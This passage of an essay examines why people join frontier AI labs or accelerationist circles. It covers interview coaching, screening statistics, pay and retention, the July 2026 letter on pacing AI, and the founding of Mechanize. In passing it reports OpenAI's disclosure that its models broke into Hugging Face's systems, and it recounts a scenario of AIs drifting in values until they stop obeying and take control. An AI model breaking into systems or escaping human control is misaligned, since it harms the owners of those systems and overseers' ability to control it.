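Amodei hopes that competition for recruits will make the labs more alike. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*, reports him saying that many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for, and that he asks new hires to tell the companies they rejected which practice it was. He says a rival that has heard this five times gets sick of it and sets up a team to do the same thing. He has an obvious interest in believing that people choose his company for its virtues. If he is right and rivals copy the practices, safety-minded applicants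 will have less reason to prefer Anthropic, and this self-selection between labs should weaken.

### How the wrong people get through

Applicants to Anthropic spend an average of $4,600 on private interview coaching, according to Bloomberg. Aline Lerner, who founded interviewing.io, said spending a few thousand dollars makes sense if it adds $200,000 to someone's salary. Coaches tell candidates what kinds of questions to expect, and some hold mock interviews.

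Much of the advice is free. Exponent, another coaching firm, tells candidates to practise "Why Anthropic?" and says a strong answer shows genuine interest in the safety mission. The career-advice blog The Interview Guys recommends having "a specific position" because interviewers discuss AI safety every day, and it offers a sample answer that someone who had never thought about AI risk could learn in ten minutes. In that answer, the candidate says that the risks are real, that subtle failures of alignment worry them more than dramatic scenarios, and that they admire Anthropic's work on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model).

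Interviewers can make answers harder to rehearse by asking about candidates' pasts. Candidates told Bloomberg's reporter they hadn't expected so much introspection about their past decisions and how they felt about them. Several follow-up questions may expose an invented dilemma. A sincere candidate who expresses herself badly may need coaching as much as an impostor does.

Even if an interview sorts most applicants correctly, most of those who pass can be people who don't care most about the mission. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply and 300 of them care most about the mission. If the interview passes 80% of those 300 and 40% of the other 700, it passes 240 people who care most about the mission and 280 who don't, so only 46% of those who pass care most about it.

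The reason is easiest to see in odds. If the interview passes a share a of mission-driven applicants and a share b of the rest, then

odds after the interview = odds before the interview × a/b

Here the odds of being mission-driven are 300 to 700 before the interview and a/b is 2, so the interview doubles the odds from 0.43 to 0.86. Mission-driven people would be in the majority only if a/b were above 2.33.

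Coaching lowers the ratio by raising b, the pass rate of applicants who aren't mission-driven. Higher pay can lower the odds before the interview by attracting people who want the money. The table shows how the result would change if coaching raised b to 60%, and if higher pay attracted another 1,000 applicants, none of them mission-driven.

| Case | Mission-driven applicants who pass | Others who pass | Mission-driven share of those who pass |
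|---|---|---|---|
| Original interview | 240 | 280 | 46% |
| With coaching | 240 | 420 | 36% |
| With higher pay | 240 | 680 | 26% |
| With both | 240 | 1,020 | 19% |

With higher pay and no coaching, the share falls to 26%, even though the interviewers are as good as before. Amodei's worry could therefore be justified even if no one has relaxed the standard. Fore reports that Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public, in November 2026, valued the average employee's stake at more than $40 million, so candidates now have a much better idea of what the right answer to the stock question could be worth.

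The example also shows that screening for motive may change average beliefs only a little. Suppose the mission-driven applicants have an average p(doom) of 20% and the others 8%. All 1,000 applicants then average 11.6%, and the 520 who pass the original interview average 13.5%. Screening has raised the share of mission-driven people by 16 percentage points but average p(doom) by only about two. An interview that tested belief directly could raise the average much more, but most of the known questions test something other than belief.

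More interviews help only if each one screens out people the earlier ones missed. If a second interview had the same pass rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, 192 mission-driven people and 112 others would pass both, making the mission-driven share 63%. But a candidate who has learned a good answer for the recruiter can use it again in the culture interview, so the second interview may screen out very few more people.

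### Whether employers should screen

The best reason to screen for motive is that a lab may one day have to stop building AI. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't continue safely. Its employees would stand to lose a great deal, and if most of them had come for the money, they could resist the decision or take their skills to a rival. A company's promise to stop is more believable if its staff would accept the loss.

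There is little evidence so far of how Anthropic's staff would behave if they agreed to a sacrifice and it proved unprofitable. The company refused to give the US military unfettered use of its technology, and it limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity work. Mills notes that neither choice clearly cost it money overall, since the Claude app rose to first place in the US app charts after the dispute with the military.

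Employers also screen for belief in their mission because it helps staff trust one another. Anthropic says a shared mission lets people act quickly together. Staff who trust one another's motives can probably also share bad news more freely. Coxon found OpenAI's staff more guarded than Anthropic's, although he partly blamed leaks.

Josh Millet, who runs Criteria Corp, a firm that sells hiring assessments, argued in The State of AI that alignment of values predicts who stays and "who speaks up when speaking up costs them something". The second claim matters if true, because critics of screening fear that employees who share their employer's values are less likely to speak up. However, Millet has a commercial reason to favour such tests, and a pattern found in ordinary companies might not hold at a lab where the shared value is confidence in the lab itself.

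The case against screening is that it can exclude the people most likely to notice a shared mistake. Schneider's worry about an ingrown workforce applies here. The Washington Post reports that people inside Anthropic treat several contestable claims as obvious, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans and that the United States must limit China's AI development. A former employee described a pervasive attitude that "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power". An interviewer who shares that attitude may welcome criticism of a safety policy but find it odd when a candidate doubts that the company should have so much power.

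The interview needn't have caused this agreement, because persuasion after hiring could make a workforce more uniform even if the interviewers had chosen people with varied views. Amodei, who says he spends 40% to 50% of his time on talent and culture, sends staff long memos and addresses them twice a month in talks that they jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". Vendrov passed the interviews with views of his own but found it hard to act on them once he was inside. He remembers that the leadership responded well to criticism but that he still "can't win any of the arguments", so he suppressed his doubts.

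In its job advertisements, Anthropic encourages people to apply by saying that it tries to include "a range of diverse perspectives". About half of its technical staff had no earlier experience of machine learning. This widens the range of backgrounds but may not widen the range of opinion about AI, since a physicist and a software engineer can both have spent years reading about AI on the same forum.

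Employers could screen for motive and habits of mind without screening for belief. An interviewer might ask candidates what evidence would make them more or less worried about AI, and give credit for a good answer from either a worried or a sceptical candidate. Employers could also have a sceptic conduct some of the interviews. This would work better for a safety organisation that tests models than for one that campaigns for a pause, because a campaign's staff have to argue for a conclusion in public.

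Some serious critics, including Carlsmith and Coxon, do get through the current screening. Coxon would have taken the culture interview in the first half of 2026, and he showed that he would put safety before the stock when he gave up his Anthropic shares that September. Interviewers who look for such people will hire some who later leave on principle, and each departure makes the remaining staff, as a group, a little less critical.

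## What pay, job moves and public statements reveal

Turning down a better-paid job is stronger evidence of what someone cares about than telling an Anthropic interviewer that they would accept worthless stock, because only the refusal involves giving up money.

In the simple model of job choice, where a job's value is its pay and interest plus m times the good it does, a person picks a nonprofit over a lab only if

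m × (good done at the nonprofit − good done at the lab) > pay and interest given up

Ben, the imaginary engineer who chose the nonprofit, gave up 6 points of pay and interest, so the extra good he expected to do there must have been worth more than 6 points to him. That doesn't show how worried he is, because someone only slightly worried but unusually selfless might have made the same choice. A real engineer might also have found the nonprofit's research more interesting.

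### Comparing offers to the same person

To measure a sacrifice, researchers need to know what the person could have earned elsewhere. Other people's salaries are a poor guide, because able people get better offers everywhere. Scott Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, found a way around this problem for biologists. He examined whether firms pay less if they let researchers choose and publish their own work. Researchers who enjoy science may accept lower pay for that freedom. But a firm that does open science may also learn early about discoveries it can sell, and it may raise pay by sharing the profits with its staff.

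Stern used the fact that many postdoctoral biologists receive several job offers before accepting one. In its simplest form, the comparison is

log of the pay that firm j offers person i = aᵢ + b × Sⱼ + error

where Sⱼ measures how much scientific freedom firm j allows. Each person has their own constant, aᵢ, which absorbs whatever makes all of that person's offers high or low, including ability. The estimate of b therefore depends only on differences between offers to the same person.

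For example, suppose one firm lets its scientists publish and another doesn't. The publishing firm offers a strong biologist $90,000 and a weaker one $60,000, while the other firm offers them $100,000 and $70,000. If the strong biologist joins the publishing firm and the weaker one joins the other, the publishing firm appears to pay $20,000 more, even though it offered each of them $10,000 less.

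Stern found that scientists were offered lower pay for jobs that let them do more science, which suggests that they give up pay for science. The result held when he left out academic jobs, but it depended on controlling for fixed differences between individual scientists.

The method could also work for AI. Researchers could collect the offers that engineers receive from, say, Meta, Anthropic and METR, and let S measure each employer's commitment to safety. They would also have to ask the engineers about their beliefs on AI risk before any offers arrived, and later record which offer each one accepted. If belief drives the choice, worried engineers should give up more pay for a higher S than unworried engineers with similar offers. The study would miss people who feel so strongly that they never apply to Meta, and beliefs may matter most in their choices.

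Comparing salaries also misses most of the difference in pay between nonprofits and Anthropic, because nonprofits have no shares to offer. The average Anthropic employee's stake was worth more than $40 million when the company went public in November 2026. That figure exaggerates what people knowingly gave up, because an engineer who chose METR over Anthropic in 2023 turned down shares that might have ended up worth nothing. People who joined Anthropic early for its mission became as rich as colleagues who came for the money, so their wealth doesn't show what motivated them.

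### Staying, leaving and switching labs

More is known about where people go than about the offers they turn down. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, measured how many of each lab's hires from 2021 to early 2023 were still there two years later. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives the figures for four companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a later study by Zeki Data, a British firm, which followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies and compared arrivals with departures.

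| Company | Recruits still there after two years | Arrivals per departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

Anthropic comes first on both measures, as one would expect if people who care about safety gather there and stay, but the retention figures are weak evidence. Anthropic had only about 40 people in late 2022. If SignalFire's group contained 50 Anthropic recruits, chance alone would typically move the company's retention figure by about six points, so its lead over DeepMind could easily be due to chance. According to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025), retention at Anthropic and OpenAI is also hard to assess because both companies were still small and young.

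Growth inflates the second measure. If two companies each lose 10% of their staff in a year, and one hires enough to replace them twice over while the other hires sixteen times as many as it lost, their ratios are 2 and 16 even though their employees are equally likely to leave. It is possible to correct for this roughly. If L people leave and r times as many arrive, the staff grows by (r − 1) × L, so

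leavers as a share of staff at the start of the year = growth rate / (r − 1)

Zeki found that research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. Combined with the ratios, these growth rates suggest that about 7% of staff left Anthropic and 21% left OpenAI. This is approximate because the growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025. If Anthropic's staff had left at OpenAI's rate, its faster growth would have given it a ratio of about 8 instead of 22, so people seem to leave Anthropic less often.

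Employees may have stayed for the shares, which were rising fast and which people often forfeit if they leave before a set date. Most of the staff were also new, and people seldom quit a job they have just started. At any company, others may stay because their visa depends on the employer or a contract bars them from working for a competitor. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's rivals were using strict contracts of this kind to keep their researchers, which may be one reason DeepMind's retention was nearly as high.

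Moves between labs also favour Anthropic. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. If these ratios compare numbers of people, they depend partly on the size of each company. If OpenAI had four times as many engineers as Anthropic, four would move to Anthropic for every one who went the other way, even if engineers at both were equally likely to switch. SignalFire's researchers expected some imbalance because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a large, long-serving team, but they found its size striking.

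More recent figures on where people went after DeepMind are harder to explain by fear of AI. Of the researchers and engineers who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, Nolan reports. If they had left mainly because they worried about AI, far fewer should have gone to Meta than to Anthropic, because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has complained that rival labs' talk is "overwhelmingly filled with doom" (according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Some worried researchers may have joined Meta to make it safer, but probably not enough to account for a fifth of those who left.

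Current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan other reasons: cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, the chance to get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public, low morale, and frustration at Google's position in the race. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish, with a six-month embargo on some papers. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." These complaints reflect the taste for science that Stern measured in biologists, and the changes behind them could have pushed people out regardless of their views on extinction.

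Colleagues also influence job moves. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure model AlphaFold, moved to Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. Moves like these aren't independent judgements about Anthropic, so counting the movers exaggerates how many people separately preferred it.

### Meta's offers in 2025

The technology news site OODA Loop reported that in the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple for its new Superintelligence Labs, and that Zuckerberg often made the offers himself. Dario Amodei said Anthropic wouldn't match the offers because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached, and that his employees were staying anyway.

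This looks like the discount predicted by Besley and Ghatak's model, where people will work for less if they share their employer's mission. But the 80% retention rate can't support Amodei's claim, because it covers two years that ended by early 2025, before Meta made its offers. Zeki's ratio of 22 arrivals per departure is better evidence because it covers the year of the bidding, but it doesn't show how many of the people who stayed had received an offer from Meta.

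Even a refusal may not have been a financial sacrifice. Suppose Meta offers an engineer $50 million, and her Anthropic shares are worth $10 million. If she thinks the shares have a 60% chance of growing tenfold and a 40% chance of becoming worthless, their expected value is $60 million. Unless she wants to avoid the gamble, she should turn Meta down even if she has never thought about AI risk. Anthropic has since gone public at a record $1.5 trillion, so people who kept their shares in 2025 probably did very well.

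Expected pay also depends on beliefs about AI. Someone who thinks AI will soon be able to do most jobs has reason both to fear it and to expect shares in a leading lab to rise sharply. A sceptic who thinks progress is about to stall has neither reason, and should prefer cash from Meta. People who joined Anthropic for the money may therefore have expected AI to become more powerful than others did, even before they arrived, and that expectation could make them either hopeful or frightened.

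### What the staff of the labs asked for in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several competing labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", including technical tools and ways for governments and companies to hold one another to a slower pace. The statement soon had 1,171 signatories, and Fortune (2026) put the number at more than 1,300 by September.

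Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Carlsmith and Hubinger also signed, as did Coxon, six weeks before he resigned. Other signatories included a recruiter at Anthropic and a content producer at Meta.

On the evening the open letter was published, Andrew Trask counted its signatories at three companies and compared the counts with the number of staff on LinkedIn. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

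| Company | Share signing | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares are approximate. Trask counted signatories by searching the web page for each company's name. Anthropic's prospectus listed 5,300 employees two months later, so LinkedIn probably overstates its size and the true share was a little above 9.8%. The Google signatories include people outside DeepMind, such as a security officer at Google Cloud, so DeepMind's own share was probably below 1.9%. These errors are too small to remove the threefold gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

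The share of staff who sign is the share who agree multiplied by the share of those who are willing to add their names. If half the staff at each company agreed, and 20% of those people signed at Anthropic, 7% at OpenAI and 4% at Google, the results would match the table. The differences between companies would then come entirely from willingness to speak.

Willingness to sign probably differed between companies. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. At Meta, Zuckerberg made his remark about doom on the day his chief scientist signed, so a junior engineer there had more reason to keep quiet. A signature from Meta is therefore stronger evidence of personal conviction than one from Anthropic. People could sign anonymously, which lowered the risk. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*,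 saved a copy of the list on the first day, when 267 of its 1,134 signatories were anonymous.

Many of those who didn't sign may not have heard about the statement in time. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, and far more than 4% of the best-known names signed. If sales staff are less likely to sign than researchers, a lab with a bigger sales department will also have a lower share of signatories, even if its researchers are just as worried. SignalFire (2026) found that frontier labs now resemble large technology companies in their sales, marketing and design staffing.

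### Why a signature isn't a high p(doom)

Signatories asked for the means to slow development in case it became necessary. Someone who puts p(doom) at 1% could want that as a precaution, so signing didn't require thinking that catastrophe was likely. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

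The signatories' views varied widely, as three from OpenAI show. Leo Gao wrote that people must slow "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" to survive. Dean Ball said he didn't know whether or when slowing down would be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. Vie McCoy opposed stopping altogether and made a promise to accelerationist followers to fight a permanent pause. Mowshowitz attributes this range to the wording, which let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger.

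The same wording may have deterred some of the most worried people from signing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who doesn't work at a lab, objected that the statement understated the danger. A lab employee who agreed with him might have refused to sign, and would then look no different from a colleague who didn't sign because they thought the whole idea was silly.

Some signatories' comments suggest when their beliefs formed. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that he had dedicated his career to AI safety because he believed highly capable AI could go very well or very badly for humanity, so by his own account he self-selected into the field. His colleague Matthew Rahtz had evaluated AI capabilities for three years and still found the recent pace of progress a shock, so at least some of his concern grew on the job. The statement also appeared days after OpenAI disclosed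 that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, so many people may have signed because of something they had learned that month.

Signing required little of executives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October prospectus as implying that it won't slow down on its own. Amodei may still have signed sincerely. His co-founder Jack Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes the pace of AI as a collective action problem, in which a company that stops alone just falls behind. But a person can hold that view without changing what they do, so outsiders can learn little from the signature about what Amodei would give up. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, argues more harshly in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that technology companies have long asked for one thing in public while paying lobbyists to obtain the opposite.

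### An earlier letter about military use

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported nearly a thousand. Engadget reported that the organisers came from outside the two companies and that all the signatories were verified current employees.

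That is nearly twice the number of people from those two companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first evening. The comparison is loose because the February letter had longer to collect names, but it suggests that many lab employees have moral views about their work that have little to do with extinction. The February signatories also asked their own employers to turn down a government contract, which arguably took more courage than asking Washington to fund research. An engineer might prefer Anthropic to OpenAI because of the dispute with the military, and a survey researcher could mistake that engineer's belief about war and surveillance for a belief about AI risk.

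### Promises to give shares away

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a portion worth $112 billion at the IPO price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The pledge is voluntary and revocable (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). If they all keep it, they will still have about $28 billion between them, or $4 billion each on average. Giving up money beyond the first few billion is a smaller personal sacrifice than an engineer makes by taking a modest salary at a nonprofit.

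Employees' pledges, especially early ones, are probably better evidence of motive, because people who pledged on joining did not yet know whether their shares would be worth anything. However, Anthropic has matched some employees' gifts by as much as three to one. At that rate a charity receives $4 for every $1 the employee gives, so the offer would appeal even to someone only moderately generous. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that so many people accepted the offer that the matching appeared as a large non-cash expense in the figures Anthropic showed investors.

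Staff who pledge to give money away don't necessarily fear AI, though. Pollard describes charities for global health and animal welfare preparing to ask Anthropic's staff for money. Woo, in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, attributes some of this interest to the many AI researchers with ties to effective altruism. The pledges fit the idea that Anthropic attracted people from that movement, but many effective altruists put other causes ahead of AI.

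Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, recalls that when he and Amodei were doctoral students, they shared a car to an event and discussed which charities do the most good. If he remembers correctly, they wanted to do good on a large scale long before the company existed, but the story doesn't show that either of them was already worried about AI.

### Belief or pay

Pay and prospects explain moves between labs at least as well as beliefs about risk do. Researchers went to the companies that were growing fastest and whose shares looked likely to rise, and those who left DeepMind chose Meta almost as often as Anthropic. Beliefs may explain why people leave Anthropic less often than OpenAI, and probably explain some of the difference in how many signed the July statement. But Anthropic's staff also had strong financial reasons to stay, and they may have become worried about risk only after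 they joined.

Sorting by belief is easier to see when it costs people money, as when someone takes a job at a nonprofit instead of a lab or gives up shares to resign, because pay alone can't explain those choices. But such choices are much rarer than moves between labs, and they are weak evidence about the thousands of people whose beliefs and financial interests favoured the same job.

Anthropic's employees will soon provide a better test. Pollard reports that many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. After that, thousands of people will be rich enough to work wherever they like, and a high salary should matter less to them. If the most worried move to safety organisations while the rest stay, retire or start companies, their beliefs will have affected where they work. To find out, someone would have to ask them before that spring how worried they are.

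## Who joins accelerationist circles, and with what beliefs

Joining e/acc takes only a label on a social media profile, so no interviewer vets newcomers and nobody has to turn down a salary. An accelerationist who becomes frightened of AI can leave by removing the label, whereas a frontier lab employee with the same fear counts as staff until they resign. At any given time, almost all the people using the label will therefore support faster AI development, even if many others have come and gone.

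### How the movement started

In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism". He later admitted the announcement was partly a joke, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Forbes revealed in late 2023 that he was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon wrote the movement's manifesto with another anonymous user, Bayeslord, around the time he founded Extropic, an AI hardware company.

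The manifesto starts from a speculative theory in physics that life arose because living things are better than inert matter at capturing energy and using it up. Verdon extends this to companies and markets, and concludes that people should help civilisation grow and use ever more energy because the universe already tends that way. Émile Torres, a critic of both e/acc and effective altruism, objects in Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that this treats what does happen as what ought to happen.

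Probably few people joined the movement because of its thermodynamic arguments. Besides the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom adopted the label. The New Atlantis notes that many of the movement's new supporters didn't work on AI. Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising* found at least seven sub-labels within the movement and suggested that many ordinary users hoped to associate themselves with people like Andreessen and Tan. A founder looking for investment might also have hoped the label would attract Tan's attention. The label is easy to adopt and can bring benefits that have nothing to do with AI risk.

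The current number of accelerationists is unclear. In a 2026 online discussion about e/acc, one person recalled large meetings in London that no longer take place, though smaller ones continue under other names. Others thought many people in technology agree with the movement but have never used its name.

### Four beliefs that could have come first

Wanting AI to go faster could follow from at least four earlier beliefs, and a person may hold several of them.

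| Earlier belief | Why it favours acceleration | Where it might show up in old writing |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be very powerful and the danger is small | Delay postpones cures and wealth | Predictions about AI |
| Markets and technology generally do good | AI is another invention that people fear too much | Praise for start-ups or nuclear power |
| Concentrated power is the greater danger | Safety rules would leave AI in a few hands | Opposition to earlier controls on software |
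| The people who warn about AI are political opponents | Their proposals look like a bid for control | Attacks on the same people over other subjects |

There appears to be no survey of what accelerationists believed before they adopted the label, and no study comparing their posts from before and after. The best available evidence is what some of them wrote or said, and when.

Many accelerationists could have held their general beliefs about technology and power long before they joined. Andreessen published "Why Software Is Eating the World" in 2011, eleven years before e/acc existed. The New Atlantis recounts that open-source programmers in the late 1990s opposed limits on how people used their code, and that technologists fought US export controls on cryptography. AI safety was a niche subject until ChatGPT succeeded in late 2022. An investor who adopted the e/acc label in 2023 had probably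 held views on markets and regulation for decades but on AI catastrophe for only a few months.

The New Atlantis traces e/acc's wider appeal to the public backlash against technology companies in the 2010s. Supporters thought that fear of technology had spread from its critics to the industry, and that fear of AI was the latest example. If that is right, asking people in 2021 whether new technology usually makes life better would have predicted who joined much better than asking for their p(doom), which many future members had never thought about.

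### What Verdon says about himself

Verdon has told the story of e/acc several times, with different emphases. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), a recording of a live conversation on X, he said he had felt isolated at Google X, a research division where he couldn't discuss his work even with colleagues. In 2021 he began holding late-night audio chats on Twitter to find like-minded people. He said the site's algorithm allows "a sort of ideological clustering" among people who live far apart, which is a fair description of self-selection. The mood during the pandemic was bleak, and he and his new friends wanted to spread optimism. He also mentioned friends of friends in and around effective altruism who had become depressed about the future, some of whom took their own lives, and called this a wake-up call.

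In Fridman's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, a December 2023 podcast interview, Verdon talked more about physics and the freedom to try out ideas anonymously. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, the investor Joe Lonsdale introduced him as having started a counterforce to people who want less growth or expect doom. These accounts are compatible, but they all date from after the movement became well known, when Verdon had reasons to give it a purpose.

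All four beliefs in the table appear in Verdon's interviews. He told Fridman that the upside of AI is unimaginable. He expects markets to make AI safe, because customers who are liable for what their AI does won't buy an unreliable one. He wants "separation of AI and state", because an alliance between government and the biggest companies could gain absolute power over everyone else. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) has a version of this idea in its headline, a question about whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", named after the US constitutional right to bear arms.

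The fourth belief is clearest in Verdon's complaint that Twitter locked his original account after he wrote that Covid had come from a laboratory. He blames the authorities' own safety research for the pandemic, and he thinks AI safety experts are now asking for the same kind of trust. His objection to AI safety is therefore partly about who would be in charge. Verdon says only that the lockout happened before Elon Musk bought Twitter, so it may have come before or after he started e/acc.

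His opinions also seem to have hardened as he voiced them through Beff. He told Fridman that Beff began as a character who took his own thoughts to a greater extreme. Over time the two merged. People who met him insisted that he was Beff, and after wondering whether they were right, he came to see the character as part of himself. This is an unusual form of socialisation, in which a founder's audience persuaded him to become the character he had been playing. People who adopted the label as a joke may have gone through something similar.

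### Did politics come first?

In the 2026 discussion, one participant argued that most accelerationists started out as political rivals of the people who warn about AI, and instinctively took the opposite side when they first heard the arguments about AI risk. According to this participant, they think AI is unlikely to go rogue but quite likely to fall under the control of left-leaning officials through regulation, and they would accept doubling the risk of rogue AI to halve the risk of such control.

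Suppose, with invented numbers, that they put the chance of a rogue AI at 1% and of political capture at 40%. If the trade raises the chance of a rogue AI by 1 percentage point and lowers the chance of capture by 20, it makes sense to anyone who thinks a rogue AI would be less than 20 times as bad as capture. Few people would think that if the rogue AI killed everyone. The trade is easier to accept for someone who has already dismissed the 1% risk.

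Most people in that discussion were outsiders, and several plainly disliked e/acc. Explaining opponents' views by their politics is tempting because it avoids having to answer their arguments. Some participants also offered contrary evidence. One thought most accelerationists were apolitical and simply expected technology to lengthen and improve lives. Another had met radical leftists who wanted faster AI so that today's powerful people would have less chance to control it.

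The New Atlantis reports an informal Twitter poll in which accelerationists split about evenly between left and right, and Verdon told Fridman that the movement's own polls also looked balanced. These polls are weak evidence because they reach whoever follows the account and respondents choose their own labels, but they do count against the idea that accelerationists are mostly right-wingers reacting to the left. Accelerationists could still share a dislike of effective altruists in particular, since people on either side can hold it.

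If accelerationists were drawn in by politics rather than sincere disagreement about AI risk, many should have been attacking effective altruists, regulators or public-health officials before they said anything about AI. Researchers could check this by comparing the earlier public posts of users who added "e/acc" to their profiles with those of people in the same line of work who didn't. But many accounts are anonymous and have no earlier history, and some posts are exaggerated on purpose, as Verdon's were.

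One participant who identified as "pro-AI", but wasn't part of e/acc, gave an account that fits neither explanation well. They couldn't rule out terrible outcomes and thought some major catastrophe quite possible, but they were committed to not banning technology whatever happened. They supported safety research as long as it didn't stop the industry. They had once been more confident that existing AI was too weak to be dangerous, but became uncertain as it improved. Their position on bans stayed the same despite this change, which suggests that their belief about AI had never been the main reason for it.

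### From AI forecasting to Mechanize

Some people have friends or employers on both sides. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, for example, signed the July 2026 statement on slowing AI despite having accelerationist followers. The host of Verdon's AlphaGrowth conversation said he came to AI through AI safety and enjoyed working out what could go wrong and how to prevent it, but thought that stopping development missed the point. He, at least, had heard the arguments about AI risk before he became an accelerationist.

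The best-documented move into accelerationist circles is that of Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who left Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, to found Mechanize in April 2025. The start-up builds simulated workplaces in which AI models can learn to do people's jobs. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch in 2022. His announcement that Mechanize aimed at "full automation of all work" drew a hostile reaction, as Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*.

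*You Better Mechanize*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, calls Epoch an AI safety organisation and describes the start-up Mechanize as a pivot away from that work. Others disputed that Epoch had ever taken a side. Many people assumed that Epoch's staff were worried about AI risk because it had received money from funders who were, and had advertised jobs to effective altruists. Mechanize's three founders may therefore have left Epoch without changing their views very much.

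Barnett's written record helps to settle this in his case. In 2023 he wrote that he thought AI was most likely to go wrong as it did more and more of the world's work, people handed over control while keeping their titles, and the AIs' values drifted until they stopped obeying. He called this somewhat likely, though not above 50%, and very bad. In April 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread he began in 2020, he listed ideas that made him more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists and less likely to support heavy regulation. He was already spending much of his time arguing against the case for AI risk. This was a year before Mechanize existed, so a stake in the company can't explain his views at the time.

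After the launch, Barnett said his views had changed on several questions of fact and value, but less than his critics thought. He said the 2023 scenario was still his best guess at how things could go wrong, but that he had chosen his words badly by not distinguishing AIs that seize power by force from AIs that gain it through legal rights and trade. He considers the first bad but unlikely, and the second probably good or at least neutral. He also expects faster AI development to bring medical advances that could save billions of lives.

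His explanation may be right, but he gave it after he had founded the company. The 2023 comment called the outcome very bad and did not give force as the reason. Either he worded the comment carelessly, or his values changed and he later read the new ones into it. His forecast changed much less than his judgment of how bad the outcome would be.

Jaime Sevilla, another co-founder of Epoch, stayed there, but his views moved in a similar direction. He wrote that he had started Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He now supports faster development, partly because his older relatives might live to benefit, and worries more about concentrated power than about a violent takeover by AI. His views changed on the job, as Jacob Coxon's did at the labs, but in the opposite direction. His case is a counterexample to the idea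 that long study of AI makes people more afraid of it. However, several people at one small institute came to similar conclusions, so they may have persuaded one another.

A campaigner for a pause called Barnett a "sellout and traitor" for crossing over, although others pointed out that he had argued publicly against slowing AI for years. Barnett says he still considers himself an effective altruist. Community members who see such reactions may keep similar doubts to themselves, which would make the group look more worried than it is.

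Mechanize now recruits among sympathisers. Its founders openly want to replace workers, unlike the earlier executives described in The Star's *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025), who insisted that AI would only assist workers. In *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a 2026 podcast page for an interview with Verdon, the physicist Stephen Hsu advertises jobs at Mechanize to readers he calls "highly selected" and says they have a very good chance of a job interview. But the best-paid job he lists, at $500,000, is for an engineer to test AI models for misaligned behaviour. Someone who fears AI might want that job as much as an accelerationist would, and the salary would also attract people with no opinion about AI.

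### Do the two sides disagree only about danger?

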